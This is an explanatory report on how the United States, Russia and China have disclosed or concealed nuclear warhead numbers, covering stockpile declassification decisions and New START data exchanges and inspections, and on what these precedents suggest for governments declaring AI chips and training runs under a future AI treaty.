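# US nuclear stockpile disclosure, Chinese secrecy during the silo buildup, and what they say about declaring AI compute

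## Warhead counts, launcher counts and the question about AI

Nuclear-armed states differ widely in how much they disclose about their weapons. The United States has in some years published the exact number of warheads its military holds. From 2011 it also exchanged detailed data on long-range forces with Russia under New START, a treaty that capped those forces and expired in February 2026. China has never published a warhead total, and in 2021 researchers outside government found from satellite images that it was building large fields of missile silos it had not announced. Researchers who work on possible international agreements about artificial intelligence have studied this history, partly to learn whether the same governments would declare the computer chips on their territory or the AI systems that developers there are training.

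### Warheads, missiles and silos

Figures for nuclear forces are easy to misread because they count different objects. A warhead is the explosive device. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to the target. A missile is fired from a launcher, which may be a silo (a hardened shaft in the ground), a truck or a tube in a submarine.

Warhead and launcher counts rarely match. The United States has 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that it holds 800 warheads for them. Each missile carries one warhead, and the other 400 warheads are in storage. Half of the missiles could carry up to three. The gap is wider for submarines, whose Trident missiles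 normally carry four or five warheads each and can carry up to eight. A count of submarine tubes therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the warheads inside.

China's new fields have more silos than weapons. Kristensen and Korda list 320 silos for the DF-31B missile and assign about 150 warheads to them. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, but nobody has published evidence that any of those missiles carries a nuclear warhead. Across the whole Chinese force, Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 warheads are on missiles, a figure they call very uncertain. The 320 silos therefore can't be counted as 320 warheads ready for launch, because a silo may be empty and a missile may carry no warhead.

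Warheads also differ in status, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the official American definitions. Active warheads are ready for use, must be available for deployment at short notice, or serve as spares. They have bottles of tritium installed, which is a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion. Inactive warheads are kept in a depot with the bottles removed. Active and inactive warheads together make up the stockpile. A retired warhead has been removed from its delivery vehicle, does not function and no longer counts in the stockpile, but it stays intact until technicians dismantle it into its parts. Parts remain in storage after dismantlement, and Kristensen and Korda put the number of plutonium cores from old warheads at one Texas plant at nearly 20,000.

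In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, apply these categories to the American arsenal. Without access to the classified count, they estimate a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed: 970 on submarine missiles, 400 on ICBMs, 300 at bomber bases in the United States and about 100 at air bases in Europe. The other 1,930 are in reserve. About 1,340 retired warheads await dismantlement, for a total of about 5,040. A publication could give 1,770, 3,700 or 5,040 as the size of "the US arsenal".

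In its last public declaration under New START, for March 2023, the United States reported a still lower number, 1,419 deployed warheads. The treaty covered only long-range weapons, which excludes the bombs in Europe, and counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many weapons were stored at its base. Under that rule, about 1,370 warheads on missiles plus some 50 bombers comes to about 1,420, so the independent estimate agrees quite well with the treaty figure.

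The estimate of 1,340 retired warheads in early 2026 is less certain. The Department of Energy reported approximately 2,000 in its 2024 release. For the number to fall to 1,340 by early 2026, the plant in Texas would have to dismantle warheads several times faster than it did in fiscal 2023, when it dismantled 69.

### The three arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

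| | Deployed | In storage | Stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 | none or negligible | 620 |

The nine nuclear-armed states hold about 12,187 warheads, and the United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of them. China's share is small but growing. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the Chinese arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. A force of 1,000 would still be little more than a quarter of the current American stockpile.

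The table's figures look more precise than they are, and some are much more certain than others. The US government's published figure for September 2023 was 3,748 warheads. The Federation's team had estimated 3,708, about one per cent too low, and the release gave them a new starting point for later estimates. For Russia, they can compare their estimate with official American statements. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at approximately 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than the team's figure.

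China has never disclosed an official warhead total, so outside estimates cannot be checked against one. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the forces they can observe reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only if they assign up to 160 of them to the new silos. Their own estimate of 620 therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's judgement. SIPRI prints nearly the same numbers, but Kristensen and Korda write both publications, so two citations for "about 620" usually refer to the same estimate.

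### Four ways a state's holdings become known

The simplest form of disclosure is a number that a government chooses to publish and that everyone can read, including its adversaries. The 2024 US release gave the size of the stockpile for every year back to 1962, with a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1994. It did not break the current total down by type of weapon or say where the warheads were. Nothing obliged the government to publish, no foreign inspector could check the figures, and successive administrations have stopped and restarted the practice.

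A reciprocal exchange gives far more detail to a much smaller audience than public disclosure does. When the two presidents signed New START, the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) said each side would give the other the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of the weapons and facilities the treaty covered, and would send notifications as these changed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the lists included the number of warheads on individual missiles. The public saw only totals, published twice a year.

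The treaty exchange was more detailed than the voluntary American figure, but it left out reserve warheads because the parties did not track a warhead once it had come off a deployed launcher. A Russian officer therefore could not have derived the American stockpile from the treaty database, although it described the missiles in detail. The public total showed roughly how many warheads existed, including those in reserve, but not which missiles carried them.

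Inspection lets one government check what another has declared. New START allowed each side 18 visits a year. On some visits, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its reentry vehicles, the parts that each carry a warhead back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Such inspections provide reliable but limited information, and inspectors share it only with their own government.

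Inspectors also need a declaration to start from, and they are poor at finding what a state has left out of it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the international safeguards meant to stop new states from acquiring nuclear weapons at first concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and how inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones. The weapon programmes behind those secret sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb, but Iraq came close enough that governments then greatly strengthened the rules.

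Many states have also refused to let inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, seismographs and other ways of gathering intelligence from outside the other state's territory.

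That is already discovery by outsiders, and the only one of the four that needs no consent. Intelligence agencies do it with classified systems, and their findings stay secret unless a government chooses to release them. Independent researchers publish estimates based on commercial satellite images, footage of military parades, translated documents and official statements by other countries. Their method works best on large, fixed, outdoor objects such as silo fields, and less well on warheads in tunnels or the contents of closed silos. Governments have sometimes agreed to make such observation easier. The parties to New START, for example, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or impede them through concealment, with an exception for shelters and established practices at ICBM bases.

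This difference in consent matters a good deal for forecasting whether states will declare their AI compute. A state that publishes a figure, trades data or admits inspectors has chosen to disclose, and observers can reason from that choice to its next one. Outsiders who find a silo field learn what the state built and that it did not announce it, but not what it would have declared if offered something in return.

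### Compute, and why anyone asks

"Compute" can mean either the chips that train and run AI systems or the amount of calculation those chips perform. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In a training run, a developer produces an AI model by using a set of chips to perform these calculations on a large body of data. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware.

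*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures computing power in H100s, chips made by the American company NVIDIA that each perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a faster, less precise format, those sixteen chips would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, required about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same sixteen chips six years. Developers of leading models therefore use thousands of chips at once.

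Chips, like warheads and launchers, are physical objects that a government could list, though there are many more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI. A training run, by contrast, is an activity with a beginning and an end, so a government that declared one in advance would be giving notice of an event. The closest equivalent in New START was its notification system, which required Russia, for example, to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left the factory.

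People ask whether a government that declares or hides its warheads would do the same with AI chips or training runs, because an agreement to limit AI would probably start from a declared baseline. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt to the most advanced AI development, have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party would have to submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. They write that declaring assets is "often a first step in restrictive treaties" and cite two precedents. Parties to the naval treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and the two sides of the US–Soviet START I treaty of 1991 exchanged the locations of their strategic arms in a classified agreement.

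The reason for this order of steps is practical. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and then set out a scheme in which governments declare their existing chips on joining. Those declarations bring most of the chips under control, so detection has to find only the hidden ones. If a large country declared nothing, its partners would have to search for all its chips, with the same kind of uncertainty as in the estimate of China's 620 warheads.

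Baker thinks worries about revealing the locations of data centres should be manageable, because nearly all states agreed to disclose where their civilian nuclear facilities were, and Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. In 2023 he also expected governments to accept less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority, though he thought that might change as the risks became more pressing.

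The nuclear record is hard to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. The United States has both published its warhead total and withheld it, sometimes under the same president. It exchanged data with Russia under New START, but China was never a party to that treaty. Governments own all the warheads, whereas Epoch AI could trace more than three-quarters of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Either government would have to get the numbers from those firms before it could declare its country's compute.

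## How the United States decides whether to publish its warhead total

The American warhead total is secret by default. It becomes public only when the Defense Department and the Energy Department, which builds and dismantles the warheads, both agree to release it. They decide again for each year's figure. Since 2010 they have agreed in some years and refused in others, under presidents of both parties.

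### Two departments must agree

Government information usually becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead defines all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data". Under the regulations in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information of this kind is secret until the Energy Department rules on it.

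The stockpile total belongs to a related category called "Formerly Restricted Data", a misleading name because the information is still secret. The two departments have moved it out of the main category because it mostly concerns the military use of weapons and they can protect it in much the same way as other national security secrets.

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires the two departments to determine jointly that publishing data on the military use of weapons would not pose an "unreasonable risk to the common defense and security". If they disagree, the President decides. In 2019 a working group of officials from both departments made the decision, according to the Associated Press story *US Halts Recent Practice of Disclosing Nuclear Weapon Total* in The Western Journal.

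The regulations forbid nuclear weapons data from becoming public automatically on a set date, as other government secrets can. An old stockpile total therefore stays secret for decades unless somebody declassifies it.

The regulations also list what the Energy Department should weigh when it classifies nuclear information and when it reviews its classification guides, at least every five years. Some criteria favour release. Officials must ask whether a fact is so widely known that keeping it secret would make the whole classification system less credible, and whether publication would help public discussion. Other criteria favour secrecy, such as whether publication would help an adversary develop countermeasures or damage foreign relations. Officials may not keep a fact secret merely to prevent embarrassment.

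### How a request starts the process

Anyone can ask for a release by writing to the Energy Department and describing the information, with reasons if they wish, under the rule in LegalFix's *What is the method to request the declassification of RD, FRD*. For Formerly Restricted Data, the Energy Department then takes the proposal to the Defense Department.

Most of the known requests for the total have come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which also publishes the independent estimates. Steven Aftergood, who directed its project on government secrecy until 2021, wrote many of the requests. FAS asked for the September 2017 total in October 2017 and got it in 2018. FAS's *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* quotes Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of classification at the Energy Department, as telling FAS that its request was "the original driver for the declassification".

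FAS filed the next request on 1 October 2018, and Weston-Dawkes replied in April 2019 that the government could not declassify the figure "at this time". According to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*, the Defense Department had objected but the Energy Department had not.

The Department of Energy often gets the blame because it sends the letters. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Dismantled 69 Nukes Last Year* says the department has a habit of refusing. The longer record suggests that the Department of Defense is more responsible. FAS (2010) reported that Defense had blocked an earlier Energy proposal to release the stockpile figures. "We get blamed for a lot of stuff that's not our fault," an Energy official told FAS. FAS (2021) described Energy as long willing to disclose the numbers and Defense as often resistant. It isn't clear which department objected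 in the refusals of 2023 and 2024.

A petition can start the process, but Kristensen and colleagues write that disclosure largely depends on "the whims of the administration in power". FAS asked the new Biden administration for the missing totals in March 2021. The government published them that October without having answered the request, three months before a planned conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In February 2024 the departments refused to release the 2023 total. FAS wrote to President Biden in March, and the government published the same total in July. Neither the law nor the number had changed since February, so the decision was probably political.

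### The record since 1993

The table lists the known decisions. For each refusal, it gives the total that the government was then withholding and has since published.

| Date of decision | Decision | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | Released | Yearly totals through 1961 |
| May 2010 | Released | 5,113 for September 2009, with the full history |
| 2010s | Released at intervals | From 5,066 for 2010 down to 4,018 for 2016 |
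| 2018 | Released | 3,822 for September 2017 |
| April 2019 | Refused | 3,785 for September 2018 |
| Late 2020 | Refused | 3,750 for September 2020 |
| October 2021 | Released | 3,750 for September 2020, with 2018 and 2019 |
| Spring 2023 | Refused | 3,713 for September 2021 |
| June 2023 | Refused | 3,768 for September 2022 |
| February 2024 | Refused | 3,748 for September 2023 |
| July 2024 | Released | 3,748 for September 2023, with 2021 and 2022 |

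All five withheld totals came out within about three years, and they were unremarkable, with the stockpile never changing by more than 55 warheads in a year from 2017 to 2023. While the totals were secret, outsiders could not rule out larger changes. In *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, its response to the 2019 refusal, FAS raised the possibility that the United States had secretly begun to add warheads, but thought it unlikely. The stockpile had in fact shrunk by 37 warheads in the year to September 2018, and it grew by 20 the following year.

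The releases after 2010 were not strictly annual, though writers often describe them that way. The government eventually published a figure for every year, but sometimes late. Boing Boing's *U.S. backtracks on nuclear stockpile secrecy* (2013) reported a retreat from disclosure in July 2013. ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon Won't Declassify Nuke Stockpile Size, Science NGO Says* (2019) called the 2019 refusal the first in seven years, which implies another in about 2012.

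The total for September 2023 was still the latest official figure in spring 2026. On 1 May, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the NPT review conference that the United States had provided transparency about its stockpile "as recently as September 2023" (Yeaw 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). That is the date of the count, which was released ten months later. The second Trump administration had evidently published nothing newer by the time he spoke, but it is unclear whether it had also turned down a request to do so.

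Some other accounts differ from the table in small ways:

- ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024) gives 3,713 as the figure released in October 2021. That was the September 2021 total, which the government did not publish until 2024. The October 2021 release gave 3,750.
- FAS articles variously date the Energy Department's early release to 1994 or 1996 and describe it as covering the stockpile up to 1994. The U.S. Department of Energy dates its release of the totals before 1962 to December 1993, and Aftergood agrees that nothing later was public until 2010. The data from the mid-1990s also covered explosive power and warhead production, which may be the source of the confusion.
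- FAS's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* puts the Obama administration's first release in 2011 and the number at 5,112. The Pentagon's own fact sheet, U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), has 5,113 and the date 3 May 2010.

### What stays secret in open years

Even when the government publishes the warhead total, it keeps most details secret. The 2024 figures, for example, did not split the stockpile into active and inactive warheads. Under the regulations, officials presume that specific deployments, yields (explosive power) and capabilities are secret. They may publish overall inventories of weapons-grade material only if those figures do not reveal the size of the stockpile.

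According to FAS, the Defense Department also blocked an Energy Department proposal to publish the yields of retired and dismantled weapons. The Defense and State Departments together blocked another that would have named former storage sites abroad.

The US stockpile grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, and the government gave no reason for the increase. FAS's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggests that the increase may reflect the new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles that the military began receiving in 2019, or the return of some retired warheads to the stockpile. The published total cannot show whether the added warheads were newly produced or transferred from one storage account to another.

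### The arguments for and against release

The Obama administration published the total in 2010 to influence other governments. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), an official said that openness would help efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and support further arms control after New START. The administration hoped that later agreements would cover every warhead, including those in storage, which New START left out. Proposing such a limit while keeping the American total secret would have been awkward.

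FAS also argues that disclosure can reassure Russia and China. If their planners can see that the American stockpile is flat and that the United States is dismantling old warheads, they have less reason to assume the worst. This argument has some force, but it depends on whether those planners believe a number they cannot check. A long, consistent series is harder to fake than a single figure, particularly when outside estimates come close to it, so the reassurance probably grows with each release and weakens when years are missing.

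Secrecy has most clearly hurt American diplomacy. In May 2023 the United States and the other G7 countries issued a statement praising governments that publish the size of their arsenals. On 6 June an American ambassador, Bruce Turner, addressed a special session on nuclear transparency in Geneva. He had to use the figure for 2020 because his government had refused to release anything newer. FAS's *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* notes that the departments rejected the request for the 2022 total on the day of his speech.

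There is also a domestic argument for publishing the total, which does not depend on what Russia or China does. Aftergood concedes that it "was not such a big secret" even before 2010, since private estimates were close. But while a figure is classified, officials can't discuss it in public. The regulations even forbid anyone with access to confirm a correct number that has already appeared in the press. Because officials may not state the figure publicly, voters cannot hold them to it, although members of Congress can hear it in private.

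Opponents of release mainly argue that other countries have not reciprocated. An unnamed official told Aftergood in 2019 that the policy was supposed to set an example and had not made Russia more open. "Anyway, it's not a bilateral world anymore," the official added, meaning that Defense now wanted more openness from China as well. The second Trump administration has made the same complaint. Paul Watzlavick, who led the American delegation to the NPT meeting in April 2025, praised the two releases of the previous four years and regretted that China and Russia had not matched them (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, 2025).

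In 1992 Congress added a clause to the Atomic Energy Act that let the President release stockpile data, regardless of any other law, if the former Soviet states agreed to release theirs in return. Congress removed the clause in 1994. The United States released its warhead total in 2010 through the ordinary procedure, without such an agreement.

Opponents are largely right that America's rivals have not followed its example. A Russian spokesman welcomed the 2010 release as a step that would build trust, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels*, but neither Russia nor China has published its own total. Allies responded more, with Britain and France releasing more information about their arsenals after 2010, though FAS thinks the first Trump administration's secrecy later gave Britain cover to release less. FAS had "no illusions" in 2021 that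 Moscow or Beijing would follow soon, but it argues that openness is still worthwhile because a government that hides its own total looks hypocritical when it criticises others for hiding theirs. That is a reasonable defence of publication, but it gives up much of the original claim that rivals would copy it.

It is also unclear what copying would involve. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026), from the security think tank BASIC, says the meaning of "transparency" is still ambiguous among NPT members after several years of papers and debate. A state can therefore claim to be transparent about its doctrine, for example, while publishing no numbers.

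The other objection is that publishing the total helps adversaries. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the first Trump administration had withheld the total to protect its efforts to deter nuclear-armed adversaries. FAS replies that the total reveals nothing critical to national security. That reply looks stronger, because an enemy planning an attack would want to know where the warheads are and which are ready for use, and those details stay secret even when the total is published. The government also undercut the objection in July 2024, when it published the total it had refused to release in February.

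Most of what is known about this dispute comes from FAS, which campaigns for release. The government has explained little in public. In its 2023 letter, the Energy Department wrote only that it did not believe release was "in the best interest of the United States". When the working group refused in late 2020, it did not respond to any of the arguments in Aftergood's petition, according to FAS's *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*. Officials may have better reasons that they consider too sensitive to share. They may also have thought the timing was politically bad. FAS suspects this was the case in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave an NPT conference a percentage reduction since 1967 instead of the expected new total.

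### Secrecy during the American buildup

Comparisons of American openness with Chinese secrecy usually start in 2010, which leaves out the years when the United States was building up its own stockpile. That stockpile reached 25,540 warheads in 1962 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, but the government never published a current total during the Cold War. It withheld the number despite outside interest, as FAS was already debating the secrecy of the stockpile in its newsletter in 1949.

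In 1993 the Energy Department released some stockpile totals, the most recent of which was 32 years old. The public did not learn the official size of the stockpile at its 1967 peak until May 2010, almost 43 years later. By then the stockpile was 84 per cent smaller, and the Soviet Union, which the buildup was meant to deter, had dissolved more than 18 years earlier.

The fair comparison for China's present secrecy is therefore the United States of the 1950s and 1960s, which was also expanding its arsenal quickly and keeping the total secret. The contrast that American diplomats draw today is real, but the United States finished its buildup long ago, while China is still in the middle of its own.

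A shrinking arsenal does not necessarily lead a government to publish its size. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1993, from 22,217 warheads to 11,511, and the government kept the current figure secret. It halved again between 2001 and 2008, from 10,526 to 5,273, but the government published the total only when a new administration wanted it for its diplomacy. Since 2018 size has explained even less, because the total has stayed between 3,713 and 3,805 while the government has refused to release it five times and released it twice.

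The United States has never published a current total while greatly expanding its stockpile, and nobody knows whether it would. Kristensen and colleagues expect the stockpile to decline slightly over the next decade, which would leave the question open. But in 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended preparing to deploy more warheads and expanding the capacity to produce them.

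## What the United States and Russia told each other under New START

The United States could choose whether to publish its stockpile total. New START, which took effect in February 2011, required it and Russia to exchange far more detailed data on a fixed schedule. Each side could also send inspectors to check what the other had declared. Inspections continued for about nine years, and the data exchange went on for almost three more without them.

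### The limits and the counting rules

The treaty set three limits for each country and gave both until February 2018 to meet them:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, whether deployed or not

A missile counted as deployed if it was in an operational launcher. The limit of 800 also covered empty launchers because a country with many spare ones could have loaded them and quickly exceeded the other two limits, as the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

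The treaty used "warhead" to mean "a unit of account, not a physical item". For each missile, the two sides counted the reentry vehicles mounted on it, including any with a conventional explosive, so inspectors did not have to establish what was inside. The START treaty of 1991 had instead assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under START, inspectors could confirm only that a missile did not exceed the number for its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

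Bombers needed a different rule because neither country routinely keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them. A count of the weapons on board would have come to zero, although crews could load the planes from stores at or near the base. The negotiators compromised by counting each deployed bomber as one warhead. The US government justified this low number by arguing that bombers fly too slowly to be first-strike weapons. Inspectors at an air base could choose three bombers and confirm the host's declaration that they carried no nuclear weapons, but those bombers would still add three warheads to the treaty total.

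Treaty totals are much lower than stockpile totals because of the bomber rule and because the treaty left out stored and shorter-range warheads. The two totals can also move in opposite directions. Figures in Seed Daily and on the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) show that the American treaty count fell from 1,515 to 1,420 between March and September 2022. The stockpile grew by 55 warheads in the year to that September. The number of deployed missiles and bombers fell by 27 over the same six months, probably because crews had taken missiles out of submarines. The warheads on those missiles would have left the treaty count but stayed in the stockpile.

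### The database and the notifications

Within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, each side gave the other a complete list of the weapons and bases the treaty covered, and then updated the whole list every six months. The list gave each silo's coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, which locates it to within about a kilometre in each direction.

Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier of letters and numbers. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology and could never change it. The owner put a missile's identifier on the first stage, on the missile's container and, once the missile was deployed, on or near the launcher. The other side could therefore follow an individual missile from the factory to a silo, into storage and eventually to destruction.

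Between updates, the two countries kept the list current by notifying each other of changes. When a crew removed a missile from its silo for maintenance, for example, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed. The owner had five days to report the change, giving the date, the place and the missile's identifier. The treaty covered a new silo once builders had installed its door and closed it for the first time.

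Each side had to give the other 30 days' notice before it began to destroy or convert a weapon. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which gave the other side time to watch the exit by satellite.

Each side reported warhead numbers only in the six-monthly updates, not under the five-day rule, so an analyst in Moscow or Washington could know where a missile was last week but have a warhead total that was months old. The two governments also kept inspectors out of shipyards, where neither side thought it could protect its sensitive equipment. They did this by listing submarines under repair as located at their home bases.

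### Checking one missile

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots and sites where the host had destroyed or converted weapons. The most revealing check was the warhead count on a single missile. The steps below come from the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, but the base and its numbers are invented.

An American team wants to inspect a Russian base with 30 missiles in silos. The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that the team will arrive in Russia, but does not say which base it will visit. The team leader names the base within four hours of landing. From no more than an hour later, crews at the base may not open silo doors, move missiles off the site or start work on reentry vehicles. The hosts then have 24 hours to bring the team there.

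At the base, a Russian escort hands over a written list of the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. It shows 20 missiles with four each and ten with six each, for a total of 140. The team leader chooses a missile only after receiving the list, and picks the one in silo 17, which is listed with four.

The inspectors use a satellite receiver to check that the hosts have driven them to the right silo, and watch the door open. The hosts remove the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, and take it to a room the inspectors have already searched. While the inspectors watch or seal the exits, the hosts cover the reentry vehicles. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from within five metres. Afterwards the team searches the room again, in case somebody has removed a reentry vehicle and hidden it.

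If the inspectors count four, the entry for silo 17 is correct. If they count six, it is wrong, and the base has at least 142 warheads rather than 140 unless the hosts have also overstated another missile. The hosts might say that the two extra objects are decoys. They would then have to convince the team that the objects are not nuclear, which they could do with a neutron detector. An object passes if the average of two readings is no higher than a threshold based on background radiation. The team can put any unresolved question in its report, and its government can raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint committee.

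One missile is a small sample, but the hosts have to give a number for every missile at the base before they learn which one the team will open. Suppose a country understated the load on one missile in ten. One random inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of catching it. Over ten inspections, a full year's quota if all of those visits went to missile bases, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. After two years it would be 88 per cent. A country that cheated on only two or three missiles would probably escape detection but gain very little.

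The team could also choose one silo that the hosts had declared empty and look inside, which no foreign inspector can do at China's new silo fields.

Some American critics thought these checks were too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* compared them with the START system, which had twelve types of inspections and exhibitions and also monitored plants that assembled mobile missiles. It concluded that only two of the main START provisions had survived relatively intact. The Arms Control Association agrees that the negotiators simplified the system, partly to make it cheaper. The critics were right that New START monitored less, but its inspectors could establish how many warheads a missile carried, which START's inspectors could not.

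### What the public saw

Very little of the information the two countries exchanged became public. Either government could publish both countries' totals for the three categories the treaty limited. In 2011, Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first release contained "just six numbers", far fewer than the two countries had made public under START.

These totals come from the US fact sheet *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, Seed Daily and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces:

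| Date of count | US warheads | US missiles and bombers | Russian warheads | Russian missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 1,737 | 812 | 1,492 | 494 |
| March 2022 | 1,515 | 686 | 1,474 | 526 |
| March 2023 | 1,419 | 662 | Not provided | Not provided |

Neither government could publish anything else about the other's forces unless both agreed. The same rule covered silo coordinates, identifiers and base maps. Inspectors had to keep what they saw confidential even after they left the job.

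Each government could, however, publish more about its own forces, and the United States did. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported one American breakdown, from before the limits took effect, that listed 449 deployed Minuteman III missiles, 11 B-2 bombers and 78 B-52s. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so those 89 aircraft added 89 warheads to the American total.

### How the exchange ended

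Before Russia suspended its participation, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The notifications averaged nearly six a day over 12 years.

All the inspections took place in the treaty's first nine years. In 2020, FAS's *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* already reported 328 inspections, at a time when there had been 19,852 notifications. The treaty allowed at most 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years, so both governments had used practically their whole quota.

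Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the data exchange continued, even after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. FAS's *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* reported that the two governments exchanged their data as usual shortly after President Vladimir Putin said he was putting Russian nuclear forces on high alert.

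The inspections never resumed. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian teams from June 2022. In August Russia refused to admit an American team, and in November it postponed a meeting of the joint commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty in January 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the department warned that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify how many warheads Russia had deployed.

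Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reported that his conditions for resuming it included an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits. It did not withdraw, which the treaty allowed on three months' notice, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

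The American response came in stages, which the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes:

- On 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its six-monthly update, the United States withheld its own.
- On 15 May it nevertheless published its three totals for 1 March, which were 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The department called these "a small portion" of the data it had withheld from Russia.
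- On 1 June it announced that it was ending its treaty notifications, which Russia had stopped sending in February. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and refused to share data from missile flight tests.

The United States continued to notify Russia of its missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. The department offered to reverse the countermeasures if Russia returned to compliance.

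In mid-2023 the Arms Control Association expected the United States to keep publishing its totals twice a year, but the United States published no more before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used in 2021.

### Russia's offer to keep the limits

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. The White House press secretary said this sounded "pretty good" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*), and President Trump called it a "good idea". By January he seemed indifferent, telling The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reported that Russia had still received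 no formal reply the day before the treaty expired.

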